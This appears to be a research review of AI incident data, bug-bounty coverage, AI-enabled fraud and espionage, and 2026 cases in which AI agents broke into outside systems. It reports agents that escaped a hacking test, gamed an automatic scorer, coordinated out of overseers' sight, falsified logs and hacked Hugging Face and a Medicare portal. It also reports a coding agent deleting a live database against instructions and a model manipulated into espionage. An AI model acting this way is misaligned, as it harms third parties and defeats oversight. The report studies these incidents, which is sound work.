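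Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the linked incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about such content. They are more willing to accept reports of technical flaws. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, as do 10 of the 14 that mention prompt injection. Only three of the 11 that mention "jailbreaking", in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's safeguards, accept reports of it, and only one of the seven that mention "hallucination", in which a model produces made-up information, does.

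OpenAI says model safety problems are not separate faults that it can fix directly. A bounty programme works best when an engineer can reproduce a flaw, repair it and close the report, and a language model's tendency to make false statements doesn't fit that process. The gap is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect harmful content. OpenAI and several others direct such reports to a separate channel, though without a reward. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The policy of Cursor, which makes a code editor, doesn't mention AI, but the company has fixed a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run their own code.

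Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the incident data also over-represent incidents visible to the press. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) account for less than 10% of the recorded incidents, but their true share could be much higher.

Piao and colleagues also found that companies updated their policies late. The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, and it did so only to exclude the company's AI product from the programme. Public reports of AI incidents involving the companies in the sample go back to at least 2012. The delay was much shorter for problems specific to language models, such as prompt injection. Some companies may have accepted AI reports under their general rules before their policies mentioned AI, so the dates may not show when they began to act on such reports.

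### Agent incidents

Incident databases do not consistently label events that involve AI agents, so reviewers have to search for them. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records for 98 agent products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" or "bot" in the title. They found 979 records, which fell to 950 after they removed duplicates. They then excluded 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between an agent and a person.

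To check what the search had missed, the reviewers read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked out, and 23 met the criteria. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 228 incidents, so the 695 in the review are roughly three quarters of those that qualified. All 23 fitted one of the review's existing types of failure. The review therefore seems to cover the types of failure in the databases more completely than the individual incidents.

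The most common of the 12 types is "boundary violation" (261 incidents), in which an agent does more than the user asked. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. An incident can count under several types.

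Every type of failure occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked alone between check-ins. Wang and colleagues conclude that giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of a failure more than whether one occurs. Their evidence supports the claim that the form changes. At low autonomy, the failure is often a wrong answer that somebody can still correct, while at high autonomy it may be a deletion that nobody can undo. But the records don't show how often agents fail at each level of autonomy, so less autonomous agents might also fail much less often.

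Wang and colleagues define "agent" broadly, and almost two thirds of their incidents involved low autonomy, including chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists and a smart speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. The Agent Incident Registry includes research demonstrations and reports of weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative system acted as an agent. Wang and colleagues kept only records that involved an actual failure or harm. Neither collection can show how often agents cause harm in use.

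The trend over time is also hard to interpret. *The CASE Framework* includes five incidents from 2023, nine from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 19, about half the total for 2025. This is weak evidence that agents became safer in 2026, and agents broke into Hugging Face that year. The 2026 count may also be incomplete, because almost all of the 62 incidents came from the AI Incident Database or from accounts published by companies and researchers, which can take months to appear.

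The reviews agree more closely on who is harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* found that the victims of generative AI were often not its users, according to the summary in *Whose Risks Count?*. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with agents. One agent removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a booking system, then reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

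### Databases and duplicates

The total depends heavily on the choice of database. When the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Counting those hazards as incidents would raise the monitor's total by more than half. The monitor starts from clusters of news articles, and one entry may combine several events. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a review of mitigations, pools 9,705 news articles from three databases, although their definitions differ.

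The overlap between the two hand-edited databases is unclear. May and colleagues reported that most entries in the other databases also appeared in AIAAIC. But when Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, they found only six in both. The sample is small, and the databases may give the same event different titles.

*Whose Risks Count?* suggests that the databases overlap more than this. It merged AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database in September 2026 and counted 2,872 incidents, well below the 3,754 records the two databases had held in June. Some of the difference is because it leaves out events before 2016 and counts later lawsuits as part of the original event, but much of the rest is probably due to duplicates. Wang and colleagues removed only 3% of their records as duplicates, so their total may count some events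 twice.

Incident counts also depend on when the data was downloaded. Richards and colleagues found 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. Piao and colleagues later counted 1,130 up to December 2024. Editors had probably added older incidents in the meantime. This delay may also have lowered the 2024 survey's figures for 2023.

### How a selection rule changes the leading risk

The reviews disagree about whether AI causes harm mostly through system failures or through misuse. The 2024 survey attributed 179 of its 240 incidents, or 75%, to misbehaving systems. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of chatbot failures to flaws in the model and 15% to intentional abuse. In *Whose Risks Count?*, the largest category of incidents is malicious actors and misuse, which is more than three times the size of the category for system failures.

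This is partly because the 2024 survey stops at the end of 2023, when generative AI had only recently become widely available. But a selection rule can also reverse the order without any change in the period, the taxonomy or the coding, as it does with the 9,001 records behind *Whose Risks Count?*. The paper compares incidents with securities filings, so it could keep only the 2,230 that involved a company registered with the SEC. It also needed one filing from before the incident and one from after it, which left 1,901. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

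| Type of risk | Share of all 9,001 incidents | Share of the 1,901 matched incidents | Incidents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43% | 8% | About 4% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% | 30% | About 49% |

The rule kept about 152 (8% of 1,901) of the original 3,828 misuse incidents, or one in 25. It kept about 570 of roughly 1,170 system failures, or almost half. A system failure was therefore about 12 times as likely as an act of misuse to remain in the sample.

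The rule has this effect because it requires an identifiable company. The press usually names the carmaker after a car crash, but nobody may know which tool a fraudster used in a voice-cloning scam. The records list no company for 1,706 of the misuse incidents. The rule also excludes companies that do not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

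Each ranking is correct for its own purpose. An agency that wants to warn the public about AI fraud needs the full set of records, because victims lose money whether or not anyone knows who made the tool, while an investor who wants to know what listed companies disclose needs the matched set. The only mistake would be to quote the 30% as the share of all AI incidents caused by system failures.

The other reviews have similar filters. Le Jeune and colleagues included only incidents in which a language model conversed with a user, most of the exchange was public and the failure could harm the business behind the chatbot. This excludes voice-cloning scams, so their finding that abuse is uncommon applies only to chatbots. Piao and colleagues included only incidents linked to known vendors. Discrimination and toxicity was the most common category in their sample, followed closely by system failures.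 In MIT's tracker, which applies the same taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database, the most common category is malicious actors. The tracker also covers later incidents, so the vendor filter may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers can also include the same event in their reviews but classify it differently. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post abuse within hours of its release in 2016, appears in two of the reviews. Le Jeune and colleagues apply the labels "misinformation" and "bias" to a conversation in which Tay denied the Holocaust. Wang and colleagues classify the case as behavioural drift, because repeated messages from users changed how the chatbot behaved.

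Wang and colleagues also include the 2016 Florida crash, as an example of unhealthy dependency. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes, despite 13 warnings. Classifying the crash as unhealthy dependency emphasises drivers' habits, whereas the 2024 survey counts its driver-assistance cases as misbehaviour by the system.

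### Incidents that the press did not report

These reviews rely mostly on published accounts, but Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners directly about attacks on AI systems. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections, of which only this survey is based on anonymous reports. The survey includes cases of reverse engineering, in which an outsider works out how a company's model functions.

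*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey, asked respondents whether anyone had already circumvented their AI systems, how many times, and what the most severe case was. Because people who have had no incident also answer, a survey like this can estimate the share of respondents who have experienced one, which a database of press reports cannot do.

Surveys can also overstate how common attacks are, because people who have suffered one may be more willing to answer. They can understate it too, because some victims may not have noticed an attack. Anonymous accounts are hard to check against other evidence.

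Published sources differ widely on how many attacks there have been. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study with 89 real-world attack scenarios from the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, whereas Tuovinen and Halunen found very few real attacks. Bieringer and colleagues' comparison shows that ATLAS takes some of its cases from research papers, so the 89 may include demonstrations by researchers as well as attacks by criminals. The practitioner survey can't establish how many attacks the press misses either. Its reports are anonymous, so it is difficult to match the 32 incidents to database entries and find out which were already public.

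## Attacks and misuse that endanger people

People who attack or misuse an AI system usually want money, information or control over something. To harm anyone, they must first get past some protection, such as a rule about who may send software to a car. They must then cause the system, or someone who relies on it, to act differently. The table shows these steps for the false car update and two other kinds of attack.

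| | False car update | Cloned voice used on a bank's identity check | Espionage with an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | To control the car | To take money from someone's account | To steal secrets |
| Security property lost | Integrity and authorisation | Authorisation | Confidentiality of the target's data |
| Effect on the system | The car brakes or steers wrongly | The check accepts an impostor | The model helps with work it should refuse |
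| Harm to people | Injury or death | Financial loss and distress | Loss of privacy, and danger if someone uses the secrets against them |

Laboratory demonstrations usually cover only the middle of the path from an attacker's motive to actual harm. A researcher who gets a test car to accept forged software has shown that the protection fails and that the car misbehaves, but not that anyone wants to attack drivers this way or that an attack would succeed on the road.

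### Cars, robots and cameras

The 2024 survey includes a case close to the false car update, in which hackers remotely controlled a Tesla Model S. May and colleagues mention it among incidents that led to investigations, software updates or suspensions, but they do not identify the hackers or mention an injury. The case is good evidence that outsiders could control the car, but the hackers may have been security researchers, who sometimes take over a car to prove that it has a flaw. It is therefore poor evidence that anyone used this control to hurt people. The survey's hotel robot is even weaker evidence, because May and colleagues mention only that it had serious security vulnerabilities.

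In the camera cases, attackers actually broke in. In one, hackers broke into biometric cameras, raising serious concerns about privacy and safety. In another, which the survey counts only as a security incident, attackers hijacked a facial recognition system's camera and gained unauthorised access. Intruders who can watch through a camera breach confidentiality and may learn where somebody lives or when they go out. If they can change what the camera shows, they also breach integrity, and a system that relies on the picture may let the wrong person in.

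Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that gained access to victims' live camera streams. The group mainly targeted Ukraine's government, its armed forces and makers of military drones, so live footage of some locations could put people in physical danger. In a separate case, extortionists who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic presents this as the extortionists' claim, and they had a reason to exaggerate because they were demanding a ransom.

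In both cases the attackers used AI as a tool, and Anthropic does not describe the cameras or chargers as AI systems. A database of failures of AI-controlled machines could therefore omit both cases.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) can't show whether attacks on vehicles, robots or cameras have become more common since the survey's data ended in 2023. It counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, but none of its crime types covers these attacks.

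### Why the survey found so few

Few of the survey's 46 combined incidents involve automated machines. When May and colleagues sort the incidents by working area, only three concern vehicles, though they also place five in the automotive domain. They could not specify the harm in 33 of the 46. In the other 13, it was mostly economic loss, manipulation or loss of privacy.

Part of the explanation is that the survey covers only AI. *Incidents Are Meant for Learning, Not Repeating* (Alrimawi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that damaged machinery without involving AI. In Ukraine, attackers entered the networks of electricity distribution companies and disabled equipment that controlled the supply. At a German steel mill, they moved from the office network to the plant's network to shut down a blast furnace and the alarm system. Attackers who can reach ordinary control software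 like this do not need to deceive a machine-learning model.

Attacks on AI-controlled machines may also have been rare because there is little money in them. Of the almost $21 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, 85% came from fraud carried out with the internet or other technology, and only 0.6% ($122 million) came from extortion of any kind. These figures suggest that criminals who want money have easier options than taking control of cars, but they reveal little about governments or people who want to hurt a particular victim.

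May and colleagues suggest secrecy as another possible reason, and add that sources often omit details of harm for legal reasons. According to Alrimawi and colleagues, a useful account of an attack may have to describe a company's internal network and vulnerable devices, which the company can't safely show to outsiders. They also point out that companies have no standard format for these reports, so an account may leave out how the attack spread from software to physical equipment.

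Alrimawi and colleagues propose that companies share a general pattern of the attack instead. In their invented example, an intruder enters a room in an office building. The company shares the location only as "target room", so other companies can check their own buildings without learning the victim's floor plan. The method was designed for smart buildings and tested on scenarios. These tests show that such sharing is technically feasible, but not that companies would take part.

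Secrecy explains the lack of reported break-ins better than the lack of reported deaths. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a car without hurting anyone, the carmaker can repair it quietly. A fatal crash would be much harder to hide, because police and regulators would probably examine the car.

Press reports can also omit the cause. If a tampered car brakes hard and nobody examines its software, journalists will report a malfunction, and a coder will record a safety incident caused by misbehaviour. The survey has 76 safety-only incidents under automated vehicles. Nothing in it suggests that any of them were attacks, but if four had been undetected attacks, the correct number of combined vehicle incidents would be seven instead of three. Regulators investigated 55 of the survey's safety incidents, so they had some chance of finding signs of tampering, although investigators studying how a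 driver-assistance system performs may not look for an intruder.

Few attacks that injured people were recorded up to 2023, most likely because few happened. For break-ins that hurt nobody, secrecy is at least as plausible an explanation as rarity, because a company has a motive and an opportunity to hide them. A carmaker should therefore not treat the low count as evidence that its vehicles are hard to break into.

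### Faked voices and faces

Deepfakes are much more common in the survey than hijacked machines. They account for at least 12 of the 21 combined incidents that May and colleagues attribute to misuse. Criminals were behind all 12, and nine had serious consequences.

A cloned voice can persuade someone to send money without breaching any security system. If the same voice passes a bank's automated identity check, the bank has given access to someone unauthorised. May and colleagues argue that deepfakes violate confidentiality, integrity, authorisation and non-repudiation, but none of these quite describes the deception itself. Authenticity, which is also included in the international standard that Bieringer and colleagues use to define security, fits better because the person or machine accepts an impostor as genuine.

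The evidence that fakes deceive people comes from real crimes. In one of the survey's cases, criminals used AI-generated audio to threaten people and obtain sensitive data. The evidence that fakes deceive machines comes from both real attacks and research demonstrations. The hijacked camera led to real unauthorised access, but the altered face-authentication apps in AVID were part of a demonstration by Microsoft researchers.

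In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it labels "AI related", with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The label covers any use of AI in a reported crime, not only deepfakes. It also overlaps with the FBI's crime types, so adding AI losses to investment losses would count some of the money twice.

According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI had not reported AI-linked losses separately before, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the $893 million. Complaints of all kinds rose by 17% from the 2024 total of 859,532 given in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. How much of that increase is due to AI is unknown.

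SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a minimum, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau itself says the AI figures may be too low. One reason is that victims of a good voice clone may never find out they were talking to a machine, and many fraud victims never complain to the FBI.

But some errors could also make the total too high. PPC Land describes the label as covering schemes that refer to AI, so someone who loses money in a fake "AI trading" investment might mention AI in the complaint even if the fraudster used none. The total also includes the victim's whole loss when AI played only a small part, and some of these frauds would have succeeded without it. Victims probably lost more than $893 million to frauds that involved AI, but the losses that AI caused could be lower than that.

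AI-related complaints also involve larger sums, with an average loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. The difference may come mostly from the kinds of fraud in which people report AI, so it does not show that AI makes a fraud twice as costly. iTnews reports that investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, while investment fraud makes up only 41% of losses overall. The average investment complaint involves about $118,500, whether or not AI played a part. To find out whether AI raises losses, researchers would have to compare frauds of the same type with and without it.

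Financial loss is also a poor measure of some of the harm. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 and referred more than 5,700 that involved minors to a national child-protection centre. Victims under 20 reported 11,316 cases but lost only $1.3 million, or about $115 per case. Victims aged 60 and over lost more than 20 times as much per case. Ranking age groups by financial loss would put the youngest victims last, although the FBI says shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help.

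These totals cover all sextortion, with or without AI. The FBI notes that some criminals begin by claiming they already have a revealing picture. Image generators make that threat more credible, because a criminal can now produce a convincing picture of someone who never sent one.

### General AI models as tools

An attacker can also use an ordinary AI model as an assistant, much as a programmer would. The survey contains early cases. Of the 29 security-only incidents it lists under generative AI, 20 involved large language models. May and colleagues attribute 13 of these 20 to misuse, such as writing fraudulent e-mails, and ten of the 13 had serious consequences.

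By 2025, attackers were using models for much more of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes large-scale extortion using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September, the company detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and took ten days to work out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

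People chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. A person had to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords in sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

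Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the number and pace of requests, which at times reached several operations per second, faster than a person could type them. The estimate doesn't measure how well the AI did the work. Claude often overstated what it had found, sometimes claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the targets had no confirmed intrusion.

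Outsiders can do little to check the account, because the report names none of the victims and gives no technical evidence for the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in how readers see the case, because the company presents Claude's abilities as a reason to use the model for defence. But Anthropic could see the group's requests directly, which is better evidence than a journalist would usually have, and it published a limitation that makes Claude look less capable.

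The campaign is also hard to classify. The attackers manipulated Claude, but the secrets they wanted were on other organisations' computers. Bieringer and colleagues separate attacks on AI systems from the "offensive" use of AI against other targets, and the campaign fits the second category better. Six of the nine collections they compare cover offensive use.

Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It finds that the method of the November campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. People suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of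 thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. In another breach, the thieves used one software company to take data from about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

The people in those records may never have used Claude or dealt with the software company. They lose their privacy immediately, and criminals can use their names, identity numbers and card details for the kinds of fraud the FBI counts. Physical harm is less direct, but locking a hospital's computers can delay treatment. Healthcare was among the three critical sectors hit hardest by the ten ransomware variants most often reported to the FBI in 2025. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints that year, with losses of $32 million. That sum normally leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and the FBI warns that it is artificially low. The figures do not show how many attackers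 used AI.

Judging what AI added to an attack is also hard. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for ways into company networks before AI, and it tries to judge how far AI increased an attack's speed, scale and depth. The evidence for speed is the strongest. One intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Skilled attackers could sometimes move that fast without AI, so one quick intrusion doesn't prove that AI made the difference. A lone operator attacking many organisations at once is more convincing evidence.

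This evidence can't be used to estimate how often AI is misused. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It also sees only the use of its own models, so its reports would not include an attacker who runs an open model on private computers.

### Demonstrated weaknesses and recorded attacks

Known weaknesses in AI systems far outnumber recorded attacks. Bieringer and colleagues compared collections as of July 2026. Huntr, a platform where registered users report flaws, had more than 2,300 entries, and a database run by MITRE, a US research organisation, had more than 2,000. MITRE's collection of case studies had 31, and the anonymous survey of practitioners had 32.

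Some of this gap is expected. Anyone with a copy of the software can test a flaw, and both of the larger collections contain reports that others can reproduce. But an attack enters a collection only if the victim notices it, realises that an AI system was involved and tells somebody. Many flaws may also never attract an attacker, because simpler crimes are more profitable. The ratio of flaws to attacks therefore can't show how many attacks go unrecorded.

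Counts of "attacks" on AI can include demonstrations with no victim as well as real attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks on AI, of which 54% targeted the model itself, 35% its data and 11% its deployment. Some of these may be demonstrations, because they come from a dataset of model vulnerabilities. Krawczyk and colleagues also cite 89 attack scenarios, which may include demonstrations too, and add that many real attacks go unreported.

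FBI complaints are a much better guide than the AI Incident Database to how many people report losing money to AI-related fraud. The database held just over 1,500 entries of all kinds in July 2026, while the FBI received almost 15 times as many AI-related complaints in 2025 alone. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since a complaint is one person's account and a single incident can have thousands of victims. But a database entry is more useful for learning how a particular deception worked, because the FBI's totals combine thousands of cases into a few numbers.

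## System failures that become security breaches

Security can also fail when nobody attacks the AI system or uses it to attack anyone else. A face scanner may let in a stranger by mistake, or an agent may break into a website to find statistics someone asked for. The owner of the data can lose as much as in a deliberate attack. In 2026, AI companies found that their own agents had entered other organisations' systems in this way.

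### Recognition errors and patient data

A face scanner scores how closely the face in front of it resembles a stored one and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects the rightful user more often, for example in poor light. No threshold prevents both errors, because two people can look more alike than two pictures of the same person.

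May and colleagues' survey includes a Face ID failure caused by such a resemblance. If a phone opens for its owner's twin, authorisation has failed, even if the twin means no harm.

A scanner that compares each visitor with a whole list of people has more chances to be wrong. If $p$ is the chance that it mistakes a stranger for any one person on the list, and the list has $N$ people, the chance of at least one false match is:

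$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and an office door opens for any of 10,000 employees. The door will open for about 9.5% of strangers, even though each comparison is very reliable. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true of real faces.

In 14 of the survey's 62 security-only incidents, the AI system's main purpose was to strengthen security. An error in such a system can itself be a security failure. Of the survey's 25 facial-recognition incidents that affected security, May and colleagues attribute 20 to misbehaviour by the system. But what they label as system misbehaviour can include human mistakes. They apply the label to a misconfiguration of Clearview AI's facial recognition software that caused authentication problems, although people usually configure software.

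The survey also classifies the unintended sharing of patient data as a risk to both safety and security, but lists it among the cases without serious consequences. It judges seriousness by whether somebody exploited the weakness. That test works for break-ins but poorly for accidental disclosure, because patients lose their privacy as soon as the wrong person reads their records, even if that person does nothing with them.

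### A deletion without a break-in

The best-known case of an agent destroying data in ordinary use occurred at Replit in July 2025, when a coding agent deleted a live database. The agent reportedly had repeated instructions not to change anything, but a model may not follow its instructions, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Security software normally checks the permissions that the computer enforces, so a delete command from an authorised account looks legitimate even if the user has just forbidden it.

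Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with its credentials, tools and the authority people have given it. On this view, the Replit case was both a safety failure in the agent and a security failure in the access it had been given. Whoever set up the agent could have withheld the power to delete live data during the freeze. That would have protected the database from a mistaken agent, a careless employee or a thief with the agent's password.

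A person can also do the damage by following an AI system's advice. The Agent Incident Registry has 36 records in which a person acted on a model's output, and 31 of them involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 of their 487 records as debatable because it is unclear which role the AI played. Without those records, the share of agent-acted cases with real harm falls only from 33% to 32%, but someone investigating a single deletion still needs to know whether a person or the AI issued the command.

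### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in a closed environment without direct internet access. Most of the activity that followed came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, also took part.

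According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents gained access to the internet on 8 July. They later found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data and posted some of it publicly. The breach mainly affected confidentiality, but agents also affected the integrity of a private code repository by changing it. The change never reached Hugging Face's products.

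The attack's scale would have been unusual for human intruders. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments never used the board, but of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

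### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Across many attempts, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion when it let them work longer.

OpenAI describes the break-in as "reward hacking", which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. It says the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions. METR agrees that they were trying to cheat, but concludes that they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret piece of data from the target software. The agents had already worked out how to produce this data without solving the task, but they expected the scoring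 system to check how they had obtained it.

OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the break-in could not have helped them.

METR's explanation is better supported, because its investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. It also explains why agents that had concluded their tasks were impossible would still try to get Hugging Face's data. If METR is right, keeping test answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack. But the investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account,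 though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

Accounts also differ on how far the agents recognised that they were doing something forbidden. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that agents had described the activity in their reasoning as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. This finding contradicts Fortune's claim but not the employee's remark, since an intruder may not want to damage anything.

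Some agents also experimented with falsifying the record of their actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and in the reasoning it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Even so, investigators who rely on an agent's logs now have to check whether the agent could have altered them.

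### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent entered a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent had internet access but lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The portal publishes statistics for researchers. When it refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found another way in. OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or left itself a way back in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the notice and is based on papers that the Australian government released on 23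 November 2026.

The breach happened early on 19 June, local time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. It notified the agency on 10 September by writing to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

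The agency had not noticed the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

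When an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare web portal, an official and a researcher judged the severity differently. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held only aggregate statistics. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes a Cambridge researcher who saw a possible "significant escalation" over other recent cases. Marles was judging the damage and the researcher was comparing the agent's actions with earlier cases, so a database with a single severity score could not record both judgments.

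The official account of the agent's other activity also changed. In September, Marles said that OpenAI's contact with three other Australian sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, had been entirely normal. The November papers show that the agent had first tried to get non-public data from the institute, which is not normal use even though the attempt failed and caused no loss.

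### Who noticed the intrusions

Cases like OpenAI's have also been reported at Anthropic and Google. The table includes the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, with the dates and setting taken from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Google case is much less certain than the others because it rests on a brief mention by bzh.life.

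| Case | When it happened | Setting | What the third party lost | Who discovered it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hacking test with reduced safeguards | Control of some servers, credentials, private code and data | Hugging Face, and later OpenAI | 16 July (the breach) and 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June 2026 | Internal research test with internet access | Non-public statistics, file names and parts of program files | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September 2026 |
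| Anthropic and three organisations | From April 2026 | Misconfigured security tests | Unauthorised access; a malicious software package also ran on 15 systems | Anthropic | 30 July 2026 |
| Google and three companies | May 2026 | Security test | Unauthorised access | Unclear | Unclear |

bzh.life describes the Google case as the first in which an AI system left a controlled test and entered real companies' systems. The Anthropic breaches go back to April, so that is doubtful. What counts as "first" also depends on whether one goes by the date of the event or the date when somebody found it.

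Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the intrusion itself. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, picked up the break-in, but the company did not know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe.

OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Staff traced a security alert on 27 June to the ExploitGym agents but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service and made it unavailable. The company made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before agents got out again.

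On 20 July, after a new alert about its own systems, OpenAI finally connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack.

The number of known cases has grown as companies have searched their records. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) mentioned four accounts on four other services that agents had used in the Hugging Face incident, plus a few more from other tests. By the time of the Australian hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was using around 7,000 specialised processors to examine around 50 petabytes of data. A notification does not prove that the organisation lost anything, but most of these organisations probably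 could not have identified an OpenAI agent from their own logs.

### Tests and deployment

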